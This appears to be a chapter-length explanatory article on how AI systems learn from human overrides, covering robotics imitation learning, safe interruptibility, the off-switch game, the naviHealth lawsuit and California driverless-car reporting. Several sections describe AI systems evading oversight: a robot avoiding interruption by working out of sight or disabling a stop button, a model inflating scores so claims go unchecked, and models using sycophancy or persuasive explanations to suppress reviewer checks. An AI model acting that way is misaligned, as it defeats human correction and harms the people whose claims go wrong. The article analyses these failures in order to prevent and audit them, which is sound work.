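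The insurer already has all of these records and could retrain its model on them. But they cover only claims that somebody reviewed, and handlers miss some errors and override some correct answers. Robotics researchers have the same problem when a person takes over from a robot during a task, and they have developed several ways for the robot to learn from the takeover.

### Learning from takeovers in robotics

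The simplest way to teach a robot is to record an expert and train a model to copy the expert's action in each situation. But a mistake can put the model in a situation the expert never got into, where the recordings are no help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors build up. A model that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is an average of up to 10 mistakes.

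Their method, DAgger, collects data from the situations that the model itself gets into:

1. Record the expert and train a first model.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation.

Under certain conditions, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². In a kart-racing game, a model that only copied a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because nearly all the laps were alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the copying model often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching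 them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

This problem is less serious for an insurer's model than for a program that writes software in many steps, because the model's answer on one claim rarely affects the next. Corrections to the program's own unfinished work can teach it things that examples of good work don't cover.

DAgger asks the expert to label actions without being fully in control. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response, or a delayed one, tends to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over and keep full control until handing it back. The model learns only from what the human does while in control. The researchers tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. The HG-DAgger model had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger model had one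 collision and left the road once, and a model that only copied the driver had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues concede that this is too little data for firm conclusions, and they warn against using the method where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for doubt. The model consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much these disagreed whenever the human took over, then averaged the later values to get the threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in situations below the threshold than in situations above it. A deployer could use overrides to help set an abstention threshold, though this would not prevent errors made with high confidence.

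HG-DAgger doesn't train on the periods when the human lets the robot act. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does. It treats the robot's actions as good enough while the human doesn't intervene, except during a short stretch before each takeover, when it treats them as bad. The human's actions serve as examples to copy. The model assigns a cost to each action, and training pushes the cost of good-enough actions below a fixed limit and the cost of bad ones above it. For takeovers, training aims to give the human's action a lower cost than any alternative.

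Spencer and colleagues trained a small robot car to take a sharp corner. Their method needed 311 examples of human control to avoid collisions consistently, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger, but the car ended up driving much more smoothly. HG-DAgger had learned mainly from emergency recoveries, so its car swerved unnecessarily. In simulation, learning was fastest with a moderate amount of intervention. The car learned little from an expert who rarely stepped in, while one who stepped in too readily kept it from making mistakes it could learn from. The method relies on a consistent expert, and the researchers left inconsistent ones to later work.

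People are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, the braking shows that something went wrong, but it isn't a good example for the system to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The step just before an intervention earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Because the system doesn't have to copy the correction, it can become better at the task than the person who corrects it.

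Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated pen-rotation task, using an expert that scored only about 10 on a scale where an excellent expert scores 100. RLIF reached 64, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger and 9 for DAgger. It reached only 28 when the interventions came at random moments, so most of its advantage came from the timing of the interventions. The simulated expert in the main test acted badly but judged well when to step in, which favours the method. With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate.

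Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested such assumptions with eight people who supervised simulated robots. The participants tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. Penalizing the last step before a takeover may therefore miss the mistake that caused the takeover.

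The timing of corrections also matters for predicting when a robot needs help. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two triggers for automatic correction. A trigger trained on situations during human corrections activated in none of 10 unsupervised runs, while one trained on the situations just before corrections activated in all 10. In one task, however, the second trigger identified only 17 of 36 new moments when a person had begun a correction.

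Q-OIL trains a robot to treat human corrections as suggestions worth trying. The robot gets its normal reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for the steps a human controls. Reinforcement learning usually passes credit back from each step to the ones that led to it, so a simple bonus would also reward the mistakes that made the human take over. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of each action's value. It uses the estimate that includes the bonus to choose the robot's actions, and passes credit back using only the estimate that leaves the bonus out.

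Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train simulated robots with six methods on two tasks. Q-OIL did best, imitating poor corrections held HG-DAgger back, and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts and the best rival method in none. Only one person trained the robots in the main real-world tests, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the trainer. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, also treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality.

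Q-OIL can tolerate poor corrections because a separate signal shows whether the robot has completed the task. An insurer has no such signal for most claims and would have to rely on its handlers' decisions.

### How wrong the insurer's labels are

On the ordinary day described earlier, the handlers review 9,000 answers, of which 230 are wrong.

| Handler's decision (invented figures) | Claims | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
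|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 226 | 88 | 39% |
| Let the answer stand | 8,774 | 92 | 1.0% |
| All | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% |

If the insurer trained only on the overrides, as HG-DAgger trains only on takeovers, 39% of its labels would be wrong. If it trained on every reviewed claim, the share would fall to 2%, but the data would include 92 model errors that the handlers missed and approved. The handlers' labels contain only 50 fewer errors than the model's answers.

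The harm from wrong labels depends on where they fall. A model trained on many similar claims tends to learn the answer that most of them have. If the 88 mistaken overrides are scattered at random among 8,770 right answers, about 99% of the labels on any type of correctly answered claim are still right, so with enough data the mistakes have little effect.

Now suppose 60 of the 88 come from a shared misunderstanding. Each day the insurer gets 80 claims for storm damage to fences, which its policies cover and its model pays. Most handlers believe that fences are excluded, and they refuse 60 of the 80. This makes 75% of the labels on these claims wrong, whether the data covers one day or a year (15,000 of 20,000). More data only strengthens the model's tendency to refuse fence claims. Once it refuses them by itself, the handlers no longer need to override it, so the override rate falls and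 the manager may conclude that retraining worked.

Handlers who have seen the model's answer also don't give independent labels. Suppose the model gives 230 wrong answers, and handlers working alone would have made the same mistake on 69 of them, but after seeing the model's answers they approve 92. The additional 23 wrong labels come from the model's influence, and retraining feeds them back to the model as human-confirmed labels. Asking three handlers to approve the same displayed answer doesn't solve this, because all three may have followed the model.

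### Remedies and their costs

In blind relabelling, a second handler decides a claim without seeing the model's answer or the first handler's decision. Suppose second handlers are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they relabel all 226 overrides, they will agree with about 124 of the justified ones and 9 of the mistaken ones. Training only on these 133 cuts the share of wrong labels from 39% to 7%, but leaves out 14 justified overrides. At 10 per review, relabelling costs 2,260 a day.

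Using the same method to find missed errors is much more expensive. Relabelling the 8,774 accepted answers would cost almost 88,000 a day and produce about 950 disagreements, of which only 83 would be real errors. Blind relabelling also misses mistakes that the handlers share. If the second handlers also think that fences are excluded, they will confirm all 60 overrides based on that mistake, and about a third of the confirmed overrides will still be wrong.

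The insurer could also give more weight to reliable reviewers. In the middle group, 66% of the overrides by Ben, who is reluctant to override, are justified, compared with 31% of Anna's. But 4.3% of the answers he accepts are wrong, compared with 1.7% of those she accepts. The insurer should therefore give more weight to Ben's overrides and Anna's acceptances, which a single reliability score for each person would not allow. Good weights require many seeded cases for each handler. Weighting people by how often they agree with their colleagues is easier, but it would penalise a handler who is the only one to know that the policy covers fences.

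Stated reasons help separate model errors from other causes of an override. If a receipt arrived after the model answered, the model was right to refuse the claim based on the file it had. Training it to pay on the incomplete file would teach it to ignore missing receipts. The insurer should either add the receipt to the training example or leave the example out. A reason such as "Policy excludes fences" is also useful, because someone can check it against the policy once and correct hundreds of labels. But writing reasons takes time, and a person's stated reason may not be the real one.

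None of these methods shows whether retraining helped. A new model that has learned the handlers' mistakes will look good when the insurer tests it against the handlers' decisions. The insurer must therefore set aside a random sample of claims for auditing and never train on them. If the new version fixed errors on 1.1% of claims and introduced errors on 0.5%, the insurer would need a sample of about 3,500 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

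The insurer can avoid investigating most of the 3,500 claims, because the two versions would disagree on only about 56. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so investigating the 56 is enough to show which version is better, though not how many errors they share. The insurer also has to renew the set of claims regularly. Otherwise the set will become out of date, and repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best on the same claims will eventually favour one that was merely lucky.

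A staged release limits the damage if the tests missed something. The insurer can first run the new version in the background without acting on its answers, then let it decide 5% of claims. If the new version made twice as many errors as the old one, this would cause about 12 extra errors a day, instead of 230 with a full release. However, problems take longer to show up in so few claims, and the insurer has to maintain two versions. Each needs its own abstention threshold, because retraining changes the confidence scores. The insurer can roll back only if it has kept the old model, its threshold and its screen settings. Rolling back doesn't recover payments already made, and the insurer should also keep labels that the faulty version influenced out of later training data.

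### When training teaches a system to avoid interruption

Interruptions can also teach a system to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery by a short route, where a worker stops it half of the time. A longer route, out of the worker's sight, earns 8 points. If the robot learns from the points it receives, it will learn to take the longer route, because the short one earns only 5 points on average.

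Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, show that this depends on the learning method. They compare two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, which both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Let r be the reward, γ the weight on later rewards, s′ the next situation and a′ the action that the system takes there. The estimates move towards

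Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a) over all available actions a

To update its value estimates, Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if a person forced it, while Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not it was taken. In the warehouse, Q-learning would value the short route at 10, as if the robot had carried on, so it would have no reason to take the hidden one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

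*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the general condition that, after enough training, the expected value of what the system has learned must be the same whether or not people could interrupt it. This also requires limits on how often people interrupt, because a robot that workers always stopped at the same door could never learn what is behind it.

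The proof doesn't cover training schemes that penalize interruption itself. RLIF can learn from actions other than its own, as Q-learning can, but it subtracts a point for each intervention, so it deliberately trains the system to avoid them. This is useful if the only way to avoid an intervention is to insert the peg properly. If the system could also avoid one by disabling the stop button or working out of sight, RLIF would reward that equally. A deployer can accidentally cause the same problem by counting every interrupted task as a failure.

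The hypothetical insurer's model produces the scores that determine which claims people check, so it can affect its own oversight even though it has no stop button to disable. If handlers checked only claims with middling scores and training penalized the model for each override, the model could reduce the penalty by giving doubtful claims high scores, so that nobody checked them. It is safer to use an override only to correct the answer on that claim, and to train the scores on audited results.

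### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible system learns as if the interruptions had never happened, so it learns nothing from the reasons for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats an interruption as evidence about what a person wants. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a person but is unsure of the value, U, that a certain action would have for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

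A faultless person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than acting, because it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. It is strictly better than both other options if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Suppose its estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting yields 1 on average, and waiting yields

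Φ(1) + φ(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083

where Φ(1) is the share of a standard normal distribution below 1 and φ(1) is the height of its curve at 1. The gain of 0.083 comes from the 16% of cases in which U is negative.

If the person chooses wrongly with probability q, regardless of the stakes, waiting yields (1 − q) × 1.083 − q × 0.083, which falls below 1 when q is more than about 7%. This threshold depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is.

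| Standard deviation of the robot's estimate (mean 1) | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.396 | 22% |

A robot that is sure of itself has almost no reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident robot would also refuse to let a competent adult switch it off.

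The two kinds of human error don't matter equally. With a standard deviation of 1, good actions are so common that waiting helps only if the person is more than 13 times as likely to stop a bad action as a good one (s/f > 13). The ratio is about 22 for Ben and 5 for Anna, so the robot should defer to him but not to her, although both are equally good at telling good actions from bad ones.

The 7% limit applies to people who err equally often on trivial and serious decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more random choices. With the same mean and standard deviation, the system does better by waiting as long as β is below 0.5, the point at which the person is wrong about 16% of the time. Their assumption suits someone who can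 see what is at stake, but not a tired reviewer who approves a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one.

The designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. The game also has no penalty for asking. With a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of more than 0.083 per review would outweigh the benefit of waiting, even if the person made no mistakes.

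A more serious objection is that the game assumes much of what a designer would have to achieve. The robot already aims to benefit the person, and its uncertainty about how to do so is realistic. A system trained to maximise a fixed score has no such uncertainty, so the result gives it no reason to preserve its off switch. Even a robot with the assumed aim and uncertainty could go wrong if it misjudged the person's errors, for instance by treating careful overrides as random noise and ignoring them.

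The game also has only one round, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. A deployer therefore can't rely on the robot's own calculation to keep the switch working, particularly if the human reviewers make more than a few mistakes.

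## Preventing manipulation of override and abstention

Retraining on corrections works only if an override reflects what the reviewer thought of the case. Honest mistakes make overrides a noisy signal, for example when the invented insurer's handlers refuse fence claims because they have misread the policy. Gaming is a different problem, in which a person or organisation gains by raising or lowering the number of overrides or abstentions. A manager's bonus might depend on a low override rate, or a company might have to report to a regulator how often its drivers took over from a self-driving car. Training can also teach a system to raise or lower these numbers without anyone intending it.

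Honest mistakes and gaming need different remedies. Once the insurer explains its policy on fences, the mistaken refusals should stop, but an explanation won't help if handlers hold back because overrides count against them. People who game a number also adapt. A handler might record a disagreement as a request for more documents, which stops the model's answer but doesn't appear in the override rate. An honest error rate varies from day to day, whereas gaming often keeps a number at whatever limit brings the reward.

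### Reviewers and managers under targets

Suppose the insurer's managers cap overrides at 90 a day because they think overrides slow the work down. The system gets 230 of its 9,000 daily decisions wrong. Even if every permitted override corrected an error, 140 errors would get through, compared with 92 on the ordinary day described earlier.

The result would probably be worse, because handlers don't know which of their overrides are justified. On the ordinary day they make 226 overrides, 61% of which correct an error. If they work the same way until they reach the cap, they will correct only about 55 errors and let 175 through.

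The cap would be easy to spot in the records. The daily number of overrides normally has a standard deviation of about 15, but under the cap it would be exactly 90 almost every day. At their usual pace, the handlers would reach the cap a little over three hours into an eight-hour shift. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would then rise from about 1% to 2.6%, the model's own error rate, for the rest of the day. An auditor could find this change by sorting accepted answers by decision time, even without knowing about the cap.

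A minimum number of overrides can do as much harm. If the insurer required 400 a day to prove that its handlers think for themselves, the handlers would have to override another 174 answers. If they picked these at random from the answers they would otherwise accept, they would correct about 2 errors and make about 172 new mistakes.

Restricting overrides can be reasonable, since many managers and most judges in the hiring and bail studies described earlier made results worse when they departed from the recommendation. But a cap on the number of overrides restricts good and bad ones alike. An insurer with evidence that its handlers do badly on a certain type of claim could restrict overrides for that type only.

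### The dispute over naviHealth

A lawsuit in the United States concerns pressure of this kind on clinical staff. The company naviHealth manages nursing-home stays and other care after hospital treatment for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. A program called nH Predict compares each patient with 6 million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home. Staff who approve a longer stay than the program predicts in effect override it.

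Shorter nursing home stays save the insurer money. In March 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth originally offered to share such savings with insurers (the article is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). Shorter stays can also be better care. STAT notes that nursing homes had long profited by keeping patients as long as possible, and that many experts think these patients often do better at home.

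*Denied by AI*, STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry summarizing its own series, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. Employees reportedly faced dismissal if they did not follow the predictions almost exactly. UnitedHealth disputes this account and says the program was only a guide.

The effect of a 1% target depends on whether it applies to the whole company or to each employee. Suppose predicted stays average 20 days and are right on average, with actual stays differing from them by a standard deviation of 5 days. Over many thousands of patients, long and short stays cancel out, so the average stay will be within 1% of the average prediction without any pressure on staff. But an employee with 50 patients would meet the target only about 22% of the time, even if every patient left on the right day. Meeting it reliably would take about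 2,400 patients, so an employee who had to meet it with 50 would need to fit some patients' stays to the prediction. If the predictions were too short on average, even the company-wide target would require staff to end some stays early.

STAT gives the example of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes recorded severe pain and showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

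#### The company's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. According to the company, only these physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for discharge, for instance to arrange home care in time.

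Walter's records don't fit this account well. STAT found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when saying she no longer met the criteria. But that was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was a different company, so this one case can't show how the medical directors work now.

UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, although the coordinators make the final choice. On that date the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the patient to a medical director. A prediction of a quick recovery can therefore lead to an early review and a possible early denial, even if the physician never sees the prediction. A target for coordinators could have the same effect. STAT's report of pressure on staff and the company's statement that only physicians deny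 care could both be true.

#### The litigation in 2026

Families of patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023 on behalf of everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth had denied through its use of nH Predict. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law preempts them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

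In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents including performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. The company must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program, but not the source code. The staff records are probably more useful than the code for investigating gaming, because a target for employees would not appear in the software.

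The court left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions to a later stage. UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all of the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), dated 4 September. The court had not yet allowed the families to sue on behalf of a wider class of patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Nearly three years after the case began, no court has established whether the program replaced the physicians.

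The court's March order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital treatment more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted both on the same day, so the increase doesn't show how much of it was due to nH Predict rather than naviHealth's other practices, or how many of the extra denials were wrong.

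The other is a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the insurers, traces it to the families' complaint. The families allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the number of wrong denials could be anything from 180 to 99,980 because nobody re-examined the rest. The newsletter also cites federal investigators, who found that patients who appealed a denied nursing-home stay won about 95% of the time, and 97% of the time if naviHealth had processed the request. A high reversal rate is therefore not unique to naviHealth, but it is a good reason to audit a random sample of unappealed denials.

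### Deployers who choose what counts

A company that has to report its own failures can make itself look better by defining them narrowly. California's 2018 rules required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars drove in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had to be switched off. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurred when the technology detected its own failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control, so the reports mixed machine abstentions with human overrides.

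The second part of the definition required a judgment about whether a takeover had been necessary for safety. Suppose two companies with equally good cars each drive a million miles, and each company's drivers take over 1,000 times. One company reports every takeover, or one per 1,000 miles. The other decides that 900 were merely cautious and reports one per 10,000 miles, so its cars look ten times better. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous. These weaknesses make comparisons between companies unreliable, though they don't prove that any company exploited them.

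The rule also covered only testing, so Waymo, which runs a commercial driverless taxi service, did not have to report disengagements when driving under its commercial permit. Companies with testing permits logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about driverless cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news.

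On 28 April 2026 the California DMV replaced the disengagement reports with several narrower ones. It had argued that the new measures would give a more precise picture of events that matter for safety.

| New report | What companies must count | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and commercial |
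| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and commercial |
| Distance | All miles driven | Testing and commercial |

Companies must also report crashes to the state, whichever permit they hold. Since January 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a danger of injury.

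Most of these numbers are harder to manipulate than the old one, because sensors can measure braking, other road users can see a stranded car, and the police notices come from outside the company. For each immobilisation, the company must also report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

Operators still have some influence over which events they must report. If remote staff advise a stranded car and it then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't seem to count as an immobilisation. If a test driver takes over because the car is about to make a bad turn, but there is no obvious malfunction, the override may not have to be included in the system-failure reports. The old reports did cover such overrides when safety required them. Software that keeps braking just below the reporting threshold would also avoid a report, though gentler braking may be an improvement.

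Better definitions don't help if the company controls the evidence. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then a Waymo competitor. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Under the new rules, the DMV may request video and driving data after a police notice.

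Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours. The DMV can therefore respond to weaker evidence of a problem, but companies also have more reason to keep even small numbers from rising.

### Deployers who change the system to suit the figures

A deployer can also lower its override rate by making the system agree with its reviewers, whether or not they are right. On the insurer's ordinary day, 180 decisions are still wrong after review. If the insurer adjusted the model until it reproduced the handlers' decisions exactly, and the handlers then accepted everything, the override rate would fall from 2.5% to zero, but 180 decisions a day would still be wrong, with no disagreements to help anyone find them.

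Ordinary retraining can have the same result by accident, as with the fence claims. An auditor could look for changes to the model that followed a run of overrides but that audited outcomes did not support. A written reason for each change to the model or its thresholds would help the auditor tell a correction from an attempt to improve the figures.

Rules applied before any review are harder to detect. STAT's award entry describes secret rules at UnitedHealth that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. A case that such a rule excludes never reaches a reviewer, so it can't produce an override. The auditor has to sample from everyone who applied, including people whose cases never entered the queue.

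### Abstention as a way to deny service

A deployer that doesn't want to serve certain people may prefer delay to an open refusal. It can have its system report false uncertainty about them, so that their cases join a queue and the refusal looks like caution. Delay can do as much harm as a refusal. Chris Comfort of Calvary Hospital in New York told STAT that patients with three months to live faced appeals lasting up to two and a half years.

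A calibration audit can test whether the doubt is real. If a model reports 70% confidence for one group of people but is right about them 95% of the time, it is abstaining on cases that it could have decided. An auditor could check this as follows:

1. Collect cases with independently established answers, with enough from each group that might be affected.
2. Run them through the model and record its answer and confidence, including the answers it would normally withhold.
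3. Within each group, compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers.
4. Investigate any group for which the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests.

Suppose the auditor tests 500 of the insurer's deferred claims from one district. The model reports 70% confidence, but 95% of its withheld answers are right. This 25-percentage-point gap is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 2 points. An audit of all claims together could still miss it, because if the district sends only 200 of the 10,000 daily claims, the gap adds about half a point to the overall calibration error.

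Such a gap can arise without intent. The model may have seen few claims from the district in training, or a new type of form may have lowered its scores. The insurer would have to correct the problem in either case, and its response would be informative, because an honest deployer has no reason to resist a correction that reduces its review costs.

The audit works only if the auditor tests the model that the deployer uses. The auditor could check this by drawing a random sample of live claims from the logs, running them again and seeing whether the scores match. The sample also has to include the people who are being disadvantaged, who may belong to a group that nobody thought to examine. Comparing waiting times across districts, ages and types of claim is an easy way to find groups that might be affected. It can also reveal discrimination that a calibration audit misses, such as a team that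 leaves some people's deferred claims until last.

### Outsiders who force abstentions

Someone outside the organisation may want to overload its reviewers. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) treats forced abstention as an attacker's goal in its own right. The attacker may disturb a system's inputs until it passes more cases to people than they can handle. Activists in California caused a version of this problem in 2023 by deliberately immobilising some driverless cars, so a high count of stranded cars is not necessarily the company's fault.

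A surge in abstentions is easier to recognise if the deployer knows how often the system abstains on undisturbed cases. Arunkumar and colleagues studied systems that decide when machines need maintenance. They used complete sensor histories from undisturbed machines to set the abstention threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of readings from such machines would go to a person. In tests on simulated aircraft engines, 2.7% of readings went to a person. The limit is an average over all machines, so one machine could exceed it without an attack. The limit also holds only if later machines resemble those in the sample.

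The deployer also has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. The insurer's handlers can clear 1,100 claims a day, so if deferrals rose to 2,000 a day, the backlog would grow by 900 daily. Letting the model decide the surplus would clear the queue, but a fraudster could then avoid human review by flooding it. It would be safer to group claims that share a source or an unusual feature, hold those for investigation, and reserve some handlers for everyone else. Claims from a storm can look much like an attack at first, so the insurer should check a sample quickly before it delays the whole group.

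### Systems trained on approval

A system can learn to influence its reviewers if its training rewards their approval. Suppose the insurer's model writes a short explanation of each answer, and training rewards it whenever a handler accepts the answer. The model can get more answers accepted by being right more often or by writing explanations that discourage checking. Training reinforces any behavior that leads to more acceptances, so the model can learn to discourage checking without any intention to deceive.

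The model might also learn sycophancy, which means giving people the answers they want to hear. For example, it could learn which handlers dislike paying for water damage and recommend refusal to them more often. The same claim would then get different recommendations depending on who will review it. The insurer can test for this by submitting identical claims under different handlers' names, or prevent it by keeping the reviewer's identity out of the model's input.

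Persuasive explanations are harder to detect. A new version might still make 230 errors a day, but give explanations that halve both the handlers' detection rate, from 60% to 30%, and their false override rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Handlers would then override 113 answers a day instead of 226, and their acceptance rate would rise from 97.5% to 98.7%. An insurer that chose the version with the higher acceptance rate would choose the new one, although handlers would miss 161 errors a day instead of 92.

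Seeded cases would reveal the fall in detection if the new version wrote their explanations. The insurer could also show some handlers only the claimant's documents and the model's answer. If they catch many more errors than colleagues who also see the explanation, the explanation is causing handlers to miss errors. The best protection is to leave acceptance out of the reward and train the model on audited answers, so that it can't earn a reward by persuading the handler. Audited answers are scarcer and more expensive, and the model can still learn the investigators' mistakes from them.

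### How well the countermeasures work

An audit of accepted answers can expose manipulation as well as carelessness.

| Situation (invented figures) | Overrides a day | Escaped errors | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 226 | 92 | 1.0% | 180 |
| Overrides capped at 90 | 90 | 175 | 2.0% | 210 |
| Model copies the handlers' decisions | 0 | 180 | 2.0% | 180 |
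| Model writes persuasive explanations | 113 | 161 | 1.8% | 205 |

All three manipulations lower the override rate and nearly double the share of wrong answers among those accepted. At 200 audits a day, the insurer would probably notice this increase within two weeks. To find the cause, it needs another measure that the same manipulation doesn't improve. A cap shows up in the times of the overrides, persuasion in the seeded cases, and copying in a comparison of the old and new models on audited claims.

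People whose decisions are being audited may manipulate the audit if they can influence it. A manager whose bonus depends on the result could choose easy claims or give the investigator the handler's notes. An outsider should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final, and the investigator should not know what the model or the handler decided. An outside auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the deployer pays the auditor and can hire a replacement. A regulator could reduce that pressure by appointing the auditor or rechecking some of the audited cases. The California police notices are similarly independent because officers don't work for the car companies.

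Outcome measures are harder to game than counts of overrides, but they can also mislead. For example, reversals on appeal cover only patients with the strength and help to appeal. A better test in the naviHealth dispute would be to have independent physicians review a random sample of ended stays, without seeing the prediction, and judge whether each patient still needed care. If wrongful denials clustered around the predicted date, that would be evidence that the prediction influenced them. According to STAT, naviHealth had published no scientific study of how nH Predict performs in practice.

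Separating pay from the override rate costs little and removes the most direct incentive to manipulate it. Managers' pay has to be separated too, because a handler with no target may still work for someone who has one. Paying handlers for accuracy instead is fairer in principle, but seeded cases measure a single handler so imprecisely that bonuses would depend largely on luck. It would be better to use individual results for training and base any bonus on the whole team's audited accuracy.
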